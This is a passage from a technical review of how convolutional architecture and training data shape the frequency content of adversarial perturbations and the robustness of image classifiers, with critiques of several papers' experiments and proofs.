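The theorems about frequency sparsity cover linear networks, and the simplest of them require kernels as wide as the image. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024), Caro, Ju and colleagues looked for a related bias in ReLU networks with short kernels. Earlier work had found that adversarial perturbations often have much of their energy at high frequencies, and some researchers attributed this to the training images. Caro and colleagues proposed that the architecture also contributes. According to their implicit Fourier regularization hypothesis, sharing one short filter across all positions biases a network toward high frequencies, both in what it learns and in the perturbations that cause it to misclassify images.

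A frequency-sparse network favours a small number of frequencies, which can be low or high because the Fourier-ℓ1 norm treats them alike. Evidence that a network favours high frequencies therefore doesn't show that it is frequency-sparse.

### Input gradients and attack spectra

A ReLU network has no single predictor β, so Caro and colleagues instead used the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels. In a linear network this gradient equals β, which they confirmed by multiplying out the layers. In a ReLU network it is the weight vector of the linear region that contains the image, so it describes the output's response to very small perturbations exactly and to larger ones approximately.

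They trained networks with one or three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They tuned only the learning rate, trained for at least 40 epochs, and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. They then attacked each network with PGD and took the Fourier transform of the perturbations.

The spectrum of an attack depends on both the network and the norm used to constrain it. For example, the fully connected predictor for the four-pixel image (3, 1, 1, 1) is proportional to the image itself, and its worst perturbations under four norms look very different.

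| Norm that limits the attack | Worst perturbation, up to sign and scale | Energy outside the constant frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0% |
| ℓ2 | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 25% |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 75% |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 75% |

The high frequencies in adversarial examples result partly from the norm the researcher chose, but comparisons between architectures are still informative if every network faces the same attack.

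### Full-width kernels and few frequencies

Caro and colleagues tested convolutional networks with full-width kernels and found what the linear theory suggests. The Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the gradient changed with depth in these networks, while the gradient's ℓ2 norm did not change with depth in fully connected networks. The perturbations followed the same pattern, which held for both linear and ReLU networks.

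Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) list the average Fourier-ℓ1 and Fourier-ℓ2 norms of ℓ∞ perturbations for CIFAR-10 in an earlier version of the work, *Using Learning Dynamics to Explore the Role of Implicit Regularization*. The squared ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm gives an effective number of frequencies, the measure used earlier for predictors.

| Network | Linear, one hidden layer | Linear, three hidden layers | ReLU, one hidden layer |
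|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 590 | 590 | 590 |
| Convolutional, full width | 460 | 240 | 390 |
| Convolutional, 3 × 3 | 730 | 720 | 730 |

Perturbations for full-width networks are the sparsest, and in linear networks they become sparser with depth. Perturbations for networks with 3 × 3 kernels use more frequencies than those for fully connected networks. VGG-19 and ResNet-18, two standard deep networks with short kernels, have the least sparse perturbations, at about 780. According to a caption in the 2020 paper, both kinds of convolutional network have smaller Fourier-ℓ1 norms, but the paper's table shows this only for full-width kernels. The sparsity that Gunasekar and colleagues proved for linear networks therefore seems to extend to shallow ReLU networks with full-width kernels but not to networks with the short kernels that engineers use.

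Even the linear results fall outside the theorem, which requires separable data. Most of the linear networks reached a test accuracy of about 41% on CIFAR-10, and a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs almost certainly can't fit all 50,000 training images. With the usual classification losses, non-separable data normally have one best linear predictor. All these architectures can represent it, so they would all compute it if trained to the lowest possible loss. The differences in the table must therefore come from how training proceeded and when it stopped.

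The spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on when training stops. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at successive stages of training on CIFAR-10. Early on, the perturbations that fooled it were large and coarse. As accuracy rose, smaller perturbations were enough, and their energy moved to higher frequencies.

They multiplied the initial weights by 0.1, 1 or 10 and found that the largest scale gave the sparsest perturbations in linear convolutional networks. This contradicts the linear theory, since a small initial scale leads to few frequencies in the regression theory of Yun and colleagues.

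### Short kernels and high frequencies

Caro and colleagues compared convolutional networks with short and full-width kernels using the half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of the energy lies. It was higher for networks with short kernels, both in their gradients and in the perturbations that fooled them. The results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the lack of useful fine detail in those images. This explanation makes the hypothesis depend on the dataset, although they also describe the effect as independent of the dataset.

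They then varied the kernel width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10, training five models per size. The share of energy at high frequencies fell steadily as the kernels widened, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. They counted frequencies as high if they fell outside a central band 15 frequencies wide, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. If the band applies along both axes, it contains 225 of the 1,024 frequencies in a 32 × 32 image, so a network equally sensitive to every frequency would have 78% of its energy at high frequencies. A larger share may therefore mean only that a network is less concentrated on low frequencies, not that it favours high ones.

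The most informative control is the locally connected network, which has filters as short as those of a convolutional network but uses a separate filter at each position. These networks had clearly different half-power frequencies from convolutional networks with the same kernel size, and fewer high-frequency perturbations. Short filters alone are not enough to produce the effect, so weight sharing must be part of the explanation.

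The linear theory also separates the two architectures, since the induced regularizer depends on frequency only when positions share weights. In a two-layer locally connected network, a hidden unit with filter f and outgoing weight a adds the piece a · f to β, and its squared weights sum to at least 2|a| ‖f‖₂. The induced regularizer is therefore twice the minimum of Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖₂ over all ways of writing β as a sum of pieces gᵢ, each confined to one window of pixels. With one-pixel windows this is 2‖β‖₁, and with windows as wide as the image it is 2‖β‖₂, the value for a fully connected network. For sizes in between, it favours predictors that use few patches of the image.

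### What Theorem 1 establishes

Caro and colleagues use the uncertainty principle to explain the effect of kernel size. Their Theorem 1 states that shortening every filter in a linear convolutional network increases the concentration of β̂ at high frequencies. The proof, given in a later version of the preprint, starts from an inequality for a single filter. For a given window of pixels and band of low frequencies, the filter's ℓ2 norm outside the window plus its ℓ2 norm outside the band is at least a fixed fraction of its total norm. A filter that fits inside the window must therefore have some energy outside the band. Caro and colleagues then multiply the filters' Fourier coefficients to extend this result to the whole network.

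There are problems at each stage:

- **The bound need not be tight.** The inequality sets a minimum for the energy at high frequencies, and a shorter filter can have less such energy than a longer one. On four pixels, the kernel (1, −1) has all its energy outside the constant frequency, and the shorter kernel (1) has 75%.
- **The inequality treats all bands alike.** With a band of high frequencies in place of the low one, it shows that a short filter must also have energy at low frequencies. It rules out narrow bands wherever they lie.
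- **The step from one filter to several fails.** It claims that the fraction of a product's norm in the low band is at most the product of the filters' own fractions. The averaging kernel (1, 1, 0, 0) has half its energy at the constant frequency, so the claim would limit two such kernels in a row to a quarter. They actually have two thirds.
- **The final layer is missing.** The proof defines β as the product of the convolution filters alone. The actual predictor includes the dense layer, whose coefficients are free, so a network can represent every linear predictor at any kernel size, including one with no energy at high frequencies.

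A short filter can't confine its energy to a narrow frequency band. The preprint adds a lemma that the induced regularizer of a given predictor rises as kernels shrink. This is correct if "rises" means "never falls", but a preference for high frequencies would require the regularizer to rise more for low-frequency predictors than for high-frequency ones. With one-weight kernels, the regularizer depends only on the predictor's ℓ2 norm, so it doesn't distinguish between frequencies. The preprint notes that the lemma does not describe the learned predictor, which also depends on the data.

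The linear theory explains the same trend better. As in the four-pixel example, wide kernels can strengthen the dominant frequency and suppress the rest, while short kernels can do so only in part. Coarse patterns dominate photographs, so wide kernels would lower the high-frequency share. For the alternating image (3, −1, 1, −1), the trend reverses, and the highest frequency's share of the energy grows from 75% to 100% as the kernel widens.

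Linear networks with circular padding and no pooling have an exact symmetry between low and high frequencies. Multiplying every training image by a checkerboard of +1 and −1 swaps the two, and matching sign changes in every kernel and the dense layer keep the scores the same. If the initial weights are drawn from a symmetric distribution, training on the altered images is therefore equivalent to training on the originals with low and high frequencies exchanged. Such a network cannot have a built-in preference for high frequencies at any kernel size. ReLU units break the symmetry because they treat positive and negative values differently.

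It would be useful to run the same experiment on nonlinear networks by retraining them on photographs multiplied by a checkerboard. The effect of kernel size should persist if short kernels favour high frequencies as such, but reverse if wide kernels only amplify whichever frequencies dominate the data.

### Planted shortcuts

Caro and colleagues also tested the bias by hiding a shortcut in the images. For each class of CIFAR-10, they drew a random pattern, kept only its low, medium or high frequencies, and added it faintly to the Fourier coefficients of every training and test image in that class. A network that learns to detect these patterns can classify the test images without recognizing any objects.

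All the networks reached 100% accuracy with low-frequency shortcuts. With medium and high frequencies, the average change in accuracy depended on the architecture:

- about 1.5% for convolutional networks with full-width kernels
- about 13% for locally connected networks
- about 31% for convolutional networks with short kernels

A caption in the paper describes both kinds of convolutional network as taking more advantage of the shortcuts, but the full-width networks gained the least. The discussion also cites the results as evidence that the bias extends to nonlinear networks, although the results are for linear ones.

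The ranking fits the hypothesis, but it would also arise if short kernels had no preference and full-width kernels neglected high frequencies. A full-width network learns low frequencies first because the coarse patterns in photographs are strong, and it may never learn a faint high-frequency pattern. A short kernel has too few weights to suppress most of the spectrum. A fully connected linear network would be the natural baseline. If it used the shortcuts as well as the short-kernel network does, the full-width network would be the biased one.

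The random patterns also spread over many frequencies, which puts a frequency-sparse predictor at a disadvantage. Planting a shortcut in one high frequency, with the same total energy, would separate a bias against high frequencies from a bias against using many frequencies.

### Pooling and preferred directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, had already asked which patterns convolutional networks learn most easily. They made a separate dataset for each Fourier wave v on a 32 × 32 grid. Every image had the form

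x = εyv + w,

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and w is random noise with no component along v. The two classes are linearly separable along v. With 10,000 training images, ε = 1 and noise of standard deviation 3, the deep networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. But on new images, even the large network DenseNet was accurate only for a few choices of v. Logistic regression, a plain linear classifier, did better.

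Removing the pooling layers made the networks about equally accurate at all frequencies. Pooling shrinks an image and merges frequencies. Averaging neighbouring pairs turns (3, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 1), but it turns the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0, 0), which removes the information needed to predict a label that depends only on alternation. For other frequencies, pooling mixes the signal with noise from the frequencies that look the same after shrinking. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derived the best accuracy that any classifier can reach after this mixing. They also showed, in a linear model of pooling, that frequencies weakened by pooling can take longer to learn even when no information is lost.

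This evidence suggests that the frequency bias comes more from pooling than from short kernels. In a linear convolutional network with independent random initial weights and no pooling, the expected squared magnitude of β̂[k] at initialization is the same at every frequency, whatever the kernel size, so any preference for particular frequencies comes from the data.

Waves are not always the right basis for describing the bias, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues defined the neural anisotropy directions of an architecture, a list of perpendicular patterns ordered by how strongly the architecture is biased toward each, strongest first. They estimated the list without training data by drawing many sets of random initial weights, computing the input gradient for each, and taking the principal directions of these gradients. When they repeated the experiment with v set to each direction in turn, accuracy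 fell steadily along the list.

The lists do not simply run from low to high frequencies or from high to low, as DenseNet-121 shows. Some directions are not frequency-sparse, such as those of ResNet-18, which look like combs of evenly spaced spikes in the Fourier domain. Saying that "convolutional networks prefer high frequencies" therefore leaves out much of what distinguishes one architecture from another.

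Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues connected the list to CIFAR-10 in two further experiments. In the first, they planted a faint code for the class along two neighbouring directions of every training image and tested a ResNet-18 on unaltered images. When the code lay along the most preferred directions, test accuracy was very low, because the network had relied on the code and ignored most of what it needed for ordinary images. When the code lay at the end of the list, accuracy was almost normal. In the second experiment, they reversed each image's coordinates in this basis, which moved information from preferred directions to neglected ones. The networks still fitted the training data, but their test accuracy fell sharply. These results concern what networks learn, and the researchers did not measure robust radii.

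### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and combines information from all of them, with weights that depend on the image's content. Caro and colleagues compared pretrained ImageNet models. Perturbations for purely convolutional models had the highest half-power frequencies, and those for transformers had lower ones. Hybrids and models built from fully connected blocks fell in between. Among transformers, those with larger patches had perturbations with lower frequencies, which Caro and colleagues interpret as another effect of kernel size. Pretrained models can differ in their training data and methods as well as their architecture, so this comparison isolates the effect of architecture less well than the CIFAR-10 experiments.

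Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar difference by filtering adversarial images. They attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers on CIFAR-10, removed all frequencies above a cutoff, and gradually raised the cutoff. Convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on adversarial and ordinary images when only low frequencies were present. As higher frequencies were restored, their accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For transformers, accuracy on the two kinds of image already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low and middle frequencies. The same patterns appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with four attacks, including AutoAttack.

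Adversarial training changed which frequencies contributed to an attack's success on convolutional networks. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet, low and middle frequencies contributed, as in transformers. Short kernels therefore don't determine which frequencies a network is vulnerable to.

Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest filtering out the middle and high frequencies to protect convolutional networks. The experiment provides little support for this defence because the attacks targeted networks without a filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for perturbations that pass through it.

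Tests with random noise give similar results. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added noise from one frequency band at a time. ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy to high-frequency noise, and transformers were weaker against low-frequency noise. RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels of up to 31 × 31, lost at most 6% across most of the spectrum. When they retrained RepLKNet with 3 × 3 kernels and the same training schedule, its accuracy loss under high-frequency noise rose from 5.0% to 10.6%. The effect in this controlled comparison, which used a large modern network, is in the same direction as the one Caro and colleagues found.

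The contrast doesn't extend to every model with a transformer. Qwen3-VL-2B, whose image encoder is a vision transformer, was about equally vulnerable to low- and high-frequency attacks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* also reports failures after removing either low or high frequencies from the images, and concludes that the model relies on both.

### Whether wider kernels make networks more robust

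A network fooled by low-frequency perturbations can be as easy to fool as one fooled by high-frequency perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a later version of their preprint that larger kernels reduced the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". Their journal article omits this qualification and presents controlling such biases as a way to reduce vulnerability.

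The preprint's data support only a weak form of the original statement, that none of the networks was robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With 1,000 steps at that budget, PGD overturned between 99.7% and 100% of the correct classifications for every architecture listed, including transformers. But the attack would succeed equally against a network that fails at 1/255 and one that fails only at 7/255, so the test cannot show whether kernel size changes the robust radius. Caro and colleagues also ran the Brendel–Bethge attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation and could have revealed such a difference, but they compared architectures by the frequencies of the perturbations, not their sizes.

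Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how kernel size affects accuracy under attack in residual networks with three stages. Each stage used kernels of width 3, 5, 7 or 9, which gives 64 combinations. They trained every combination against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and tested it with four attacks. Larger kernels did not generally improve robustness. They helped noticeably when the images were enlarged to 128 × 128 pixels, especially on Tiny ImageNet, but accuracy under attack was still lower than with the original images. The paper recommends keeping 3 × 3 kernels.

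In linear models, adversarial training can outweigh the architecture's bias, so it may hide an effect that ordinary training would show. The linear theory also gives no general rule for ℓ∞ attacks, since wider kernels lowered the ℓ∞ radius for some four-pixel training sets and raised it for others.

Huang and colleagues' results on depth are another reason not to assume that findings from linear networks apply directly to nonlinear ones. Boland and Pinson concluded that robustness falls with depth in linear convolutional networks, but Huang and colleagues found no substantial correlation between total depth and robustness among 343 adversarially trained residual networks. With a fixed computing budget, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, up to a point.

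Chen, Zhang and colleagues are more positive about wide kernels. They attacked RepLKNet, ResNet-50 and a transformer, none of them adversarially trained, and RepLKNet kept the highest accuracy under strong attacks. With the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3, it classified 35.7% of images correctly, while the other two failed completely. However, this attack takes only one step, so it can miss perturbations that an iterative attack would find. Their iterative tests started with five steps of PGD and budgets of at most 0.008.

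In a third test, they transferred perturbations from a transformer to several convolutional networks. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, these fooled RepLKNet 39.2% of the time, ResNet-50 47.7%, and BiT, a large network with 3 × 3 kernels, 44.6%. The networks differ in more than kernel size, so these gaps can't be attributed to the kernels. The experiment that changed only RepLKNet's kernels from 31 × 31 to 3 × 3 could have isolated the effect of kernel size, but its reported results cover noise, hidden image regions and unusual or corrupted photographs, not adversarial attacks.

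Those other results were clearly worse with short kernels. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, accuracy fell from 29.4% to 14.6%. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also reports better scores on robustness benchmarks as kernels grow from 5 to 13 pixels, with diminishing gains. Wider kernels seem to help with several kinds of unusual image, but the evidence on adversarial perturbations is mixed.

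### The missing test in several norms

The linear theory predicts how differences in robustness between architectures depend on the norm. No published study appears to have tested this prediction by training convolutional and other nonlinear networks on the same data and comparing their robust radii under the ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and Fourier-ℓ∞ norms.

The nearest results come from *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022), which compares networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Convolutional networks were more accurate than transformers under these attacks, but much less accurate than most of them under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 attack left a ResNet with 15.9% accuracy and the transformer PVTv2 with 46.1%. The paper suggests that convolutional networks overfit to the kind of attack used in training.

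The theory doesn't cover this result, because it assumes full-width kernels and ordinary training, and neither applies here. The result appears to conflict with the theory because a frequency-sparse linear predictor on a large image has a large ℓ1 radius compared with its ℓ2 radius. It does show that the ranking of two architectures can reverse when the norm changes, so the usual ℓ∞ benchmarks can't replace the missing measurements.

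The direct test described earlier compares the Fourier-ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii of convolutional and fully connected networks. Dividing one radius by the other within each network would make the comparison easier to interpret, because for a linear predictor the score cancels:

(Fourier-ℓ∞ radius) / (ℓ2 radius) = ‖β‖₂ / ‖β̂‖₁ = 1/√Q_eff,

where Q_eff is the effective number of frequencies. In the four-pixel example, the ratio is 3/3 = 1 for the two-layer convolutional network with full-width kernels, which uses one frequency, and 2/3.46 = 0.58 for the fully connected one, whose Q_eff is 3. For nonlinear networks, attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation can estimate both radii. If the bias carries over, networks with full-width kernels should have a higher ratio than fully connected networks trained on the same images, even when the two differ in accuracy. Ortega Caro and colleagues'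 perturbation spectra suggest that networks with 3 × 3 kernels would not.

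## What the training data contribute

A rival explanation is that the training images determine which frequencies a network is sensitive to. On this account, the network learns to use the frequencies that carry information about the labels, which makes it vulnerable to changes in them. If fine detail helps to tell cats from dogs, for example, the network learns to rely on it, and an attacker can change the network's answer by altering that detail.

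### Fine detail that predicts the label

Wang, Wu and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples can arise in this way (*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2019). They split CIFAR-10 images into a coarse part, with frequencies up to a radius r, and a fine part with the rest. They showed eight test images, split at r = 12, for which a ResNet-18 classified the original and the fine part correctly but misclassified the coarse part. To a person, the coarse part looks almost identical to the original and the fine part is barely visible.

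Networks trained on only the coarse or fine part of each image were also tested on ordinary images. Those trained on coarse parts reached 62% accuracy at radius r = 4 and 77% at r = 16. Those trained on fine parts fitted their training data well but reached only 20% test accuracy at r = 4 and roughly the 10% expected from guessing at larger radii. The ordinary test images also contained coarse patterns that these networks had never seen, so their low accuracy doesn't show that fine detail lacks label information.

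Another experiment changed only the labels. After one epoch, a ResNet-18 trained on the true labels could classify about 40% of the training images from their coarse parts (r = 4). When trained on randomly shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing from the coarse parts at that radius, even when it had memorized the training set. The early preference for coarse patterns therefore depends on their connection to the labels.

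If fine detail makes networks fragile, smoothing their filters should make them more robust. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network by adding to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours. Accuracy under a PGD attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86% to 63%. The increase is very weak evidence of robustness, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10% under any attack. Adversarial training also produced smoother filters, but it reached 40% accuracy under attack, which smoothing alone did not match.

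### Different datasets, different perturbations

Much of the evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency comes from CIFAR-10. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet using the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns. For ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks, the perturbation gradients were strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low and middle frequencies on the other two datasets.

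Adversarial training moved the CIFAR-10 gradients towards lower frequencies, an effect other researchers had taken to be general. On the other two datasets, the gradients were already concentrated at low frequencies before adversarial training. The differences between datasets also appeared with VGG-16, with ℓ2 attacks and with ImageNet photographs at reduced sizes. However, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are both convolutional networks with short kernels, so comparing them gives little evidence about architecture in general.

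Maiya and colleagues also trained 36 networks per dataset on images with some frequencies randomly removed, and tested them on complete images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The drop on CIFAR-10 is small partly because a network can learn a good deal about the labels from either coarse or fine patterns alone. The networks also still saw some low frequencies, because the removal was random.

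### Robust radii, one band at a time

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a network's answer when the attacker can use only one band of frequencies. They call this distance a margin, but in the terminology used here it is a robust radius restricted to a band. For a linear predictor, the radius in band S is

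|⟨β, x⟩| / √( Σ |β̂[k]|² ), with the sum over the frequencies k in S.

A small radius therefore means the predictor relies heavily on that band. If β̂ is zero throughout the band, no perturbation there can change the prediction.

On MNIST and ImageNet, networks had small radii at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the radii were similar across the spectrum. To test whether the data caused this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, so that coarse patterns became fine ones, and trained new networks. The radii on MNIST and ImageNet largely reversed too, although not into an exact mirror image, while those on CIFAR-10 had little variation to reverse.

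A DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed had much larger radii at high frequencies than one trained on the original images. It still classified 89.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the network trained on the originals. The network trained on the originals classified only 27% of the filtered images correctly, but a few epochs of further training on filtered images removed its sensitivity to high frequencies.

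Fine detail in CIFAR-10 carries label information. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mix of coarse-only and fine-only images, it classified 57% of the fine-only test images correctly.

A network can ignore informative frequencies, so label information in a band does not necessarily make the network fragile there. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits without their low frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy, so the remaining frequencies were almost enough to identify the digit. Yet networks trained on ordinary MNIST had large radii at high frequencies.

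The size of a useful feature also matters. In a synthetic test, a fully connected network could separate two classes either with a simple threshold along one direction or with an alternating pattern along another. When the classes were less than 0.2 from the threshold, the network relied almost entirely on the alternating pattern. When the distance was above 0.5, it used the threshold instead. It classified the test data perfectly in both cases.

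### The case for low frequencies

If training data determine which frequencies a network uses, training it to use coarse, low-frequency patterns might make it robust. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, found support for this in networks trained to imitate brain activity as well as to classify images. One network learned to represent images as similar when recordings from the visual cortex of mice showed similar responses to them, and another learned to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys.

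Frequency reliance was measured in two ways. The half-power frequency, also used by Caro and colleagues, describes the perturbations that fool a network. The reversal frequency is measured with hybrid images, which combine the coarse part of one image with the fine part of another. It is the dividing frequency at which the network is equally likely to choose either image's label, so a low value means that a small coarse part is enough to determine the label.

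| Network | Average smallest ℓ∞ perturbation | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18, mouse data | 3.09/255 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| VGG-19, monkey data | 2.64/255 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The ResNets classified CIFAR-10 images and the VGGs classified TinyImageNet images, all in greyscale. Training on mouse data more than doubled the smallest perturbation and clearly lowered both frequencies. Training on monkey data increased the smallest perturbation by 37% but hardly changed the half-power frequency. Li and colleagues suggest that the monkey recordings also encode robust features that are not low-frequency.

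They found the same association in CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial attacks or common corruptions. The perturbations that fooled these networks had lower half-power frequencies than those that fooled ordinary ones, and networks with lower half-power frequencies tended to take larger perturbations to fool. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a related pattern inside robust networks, whose units prefer spatial frequencies closer to those preferred by neurons in monkey visual cortex.

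These findings are correlations, but Li and colleagues also intervened by placing a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18. The blur improved robustness to both adversarial attacks and image corruptions, though too much of it reduced accuracy on corrupted images. A simple division into low and high frequencies explained the results less well on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

In the linear theory, blurring can't increase the largest possible ℓ2 radius on the training set, because a blur followed by a linear predictor is itself a linear predictor. Blurring can, however, reduce that radius. For the images (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1 and (1, 3, 1, 1) with label −1, the best ℓ2 radius is 1.41. Removing the alternating pattern, which is the highest frequency, lowers it to 1. Blurring can improve robustness only when training would otherwise end at a less robust predictor, which can happen in nonlinear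 networks.

The benefit also varies between datasets. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) added a penalty that made a network give similar outputs for an image and its coarse part. They also tried extending the penalty to the image's fine part. The table gives the highest accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

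| Dataset | Coarse part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet (ten broad classes) | 0% | 36% |

Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to the frequencies that carry label information, which are mostly low in SVHN but extend across the spectrum in the other two datasets. They used a different architecture for each dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Even on SVHN, the penalty gave no robustness at one of the cutoffs they tried.

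### Changing the frequencies without the robustness

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether frequency reliance explains the robustness of brain-guided networks. They began with seven ResNet-18 networks whose internal representations had been aligned with activity in seven regions of the human visual system, and compared them with four controls, including an unguided network and networks guided by noise or mismatched brain responses. Aligning networks with later visual regions generally made them more robust.

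The frequencies each network relied on were estimated from the distribution of energy in successful ℓ∞ perturbations. Robustness was strongly correlated with the share of energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image (a rank correlation of 0.98) and with the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87). The 28–56 cycle band is the "human channel", which earlier work had identified as critical for human object recognition. Robustness was negatively correlated with the share between 56 and 112 cycles (−0.81) and with the share between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67), so reliance on lower frequencies was not always associated with greater robustness.

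Next they tried to produce these shifts directly, in new ResNet-18 networks trained without brain data. They altered 30% or 50% of the training images, and none of the test images, by scrambling the phases outside a chosen band. This preserves the strength of every frequency but destroys the shapes that the scrambled frequencies form, so most of the label information in the altered images is in the chosen band.

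| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28–56 cycles | lower, especially when more images were altered |
| below 3.5 cycles | similar or slightly higher |
| a wider range of low frequencies | similar or slightly higher |
| 28–56 cycles in some images, below 3.5 in others | lower |
| all except 28–56 cycles | lower |
| all except those below 3.5 cycles | lower still |

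The perturbation energy moved towards the intact bands, as the data account predicts, but robustness did not increase accordingly. In a comparison with more closely matched training, low-frequency training shifted the perturbation spectrum two to four times as much as brain guidance did. One of the two networks trained this way was no more robust than any of the brain-guided networks. The other was only as robust as a network whose reliance on low frequencies had barely changed. Filtering the training images alone did not improve robustness.

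Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. Their printed formula for manipulating the human channel centres the mask at about 23 cycles, below the stated band, and would give it only about a sixth of its full strength in the middle of that band. The measured perturbations did shift towards the intended frequencies, so this may be a misprint. The experiments also used only one architecture and 50 ImageNet classes, and measured robustness with ℓ∞ attacks.

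Two linear predictors can rely on the same frequencies but differ in robustness, because robustness also depends on phase, which a magnitude spectrum omits. The fully connected network trained on (3, 1, 1, 1) has β̂ = (3, 1, 1, 1)/12 and an ℓ2 radius of 3.46. Reversing the signs of the last three coefficients gives β̂ = (3, −1, −1, −1)/12. The energy at every frequency and the perturbation spectra under an ℓ2 limit stay the same, but the radius falls to 1.73 because the last three terms now subtract from the training image's score instead of adding to it, which halves the score.

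### Penalty and constraints

In the linear theory, the architecture determines the penalty R(β), and the data determine the constraints under which training minimizes it.

The training data affect both networks through z, the weighted sum of training examples that sets the direction of the gradient. A fully connected network uses every frequency in z, while a two-layer convolutional network with full-width kernels uses only the strongest. A frequency missing from all the training images is also missing from z, so neither network uses it.

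The table gives the ℓ2 radius in each band for three four-pixel training sets. A dash means that no perturbation in that band can change the answer.

| Training images | Network | Constant pattern | One cycle | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1), label +1 | Fully connected | 4 | 8.5 | 12 |
| | Convolutional | 3 | – | – |
| (3, −1, 1, −1), label +1 | Fully connected | 12 | 8.5 | 4 |
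| | Convolutional | – | – | 3 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1), label +1, and (1, 3, 1, 1), label −1 | Fully connected | – | 2 | 2 |
| | Convolutional | – | – | 1 |

The training data determine which frequencies are useful, and the penalty determines how many of them the network keeps. Swapping the low and high frequencies in the training image swaps the radii of both networks. In the last training set, neither network uses the constant pattern, because it is identical in both images. The one-cycle waves differ between the images and so carry label information, but only the fully connected network uses them.

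### Findings that separate the two accounts

Most results from altered datasets are compatible with both accounts. Even a linear network without convolution would be sensitive to different frequencies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, reverse its radii when the frequencies are reversed, and ignore frequencies missing from its training images. These results count against a fixed preference for high frequencies strong enough to override the data, but not against a preference for few frequencies, whether high or low.

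Comparisons that hold the data fixed and change the architecture are more informative. Chen and colleagues found that different frequencies contributed to attacks on convolutional networks and transformers on the same CIFAR-10 images, a difference the data alone can't explain. The data alone also can't explain why networks with pooling learned some waves much better than others in the earlier experiments on neural anisotropy directions, since every wave identified the label equally well.

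Accuracy figures for the reversed CIFAR-10 images, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list without discussing this point, provide further evidence of the architecture's influence. Like the sign changes considered earlier, this reversal preserves inner products between images, so a fully connected network with normally distributed initial weights should learn equally well from both versions and be equally robust to ℓ2 attacks. Convolutional networks were not equally robust on the two versions.

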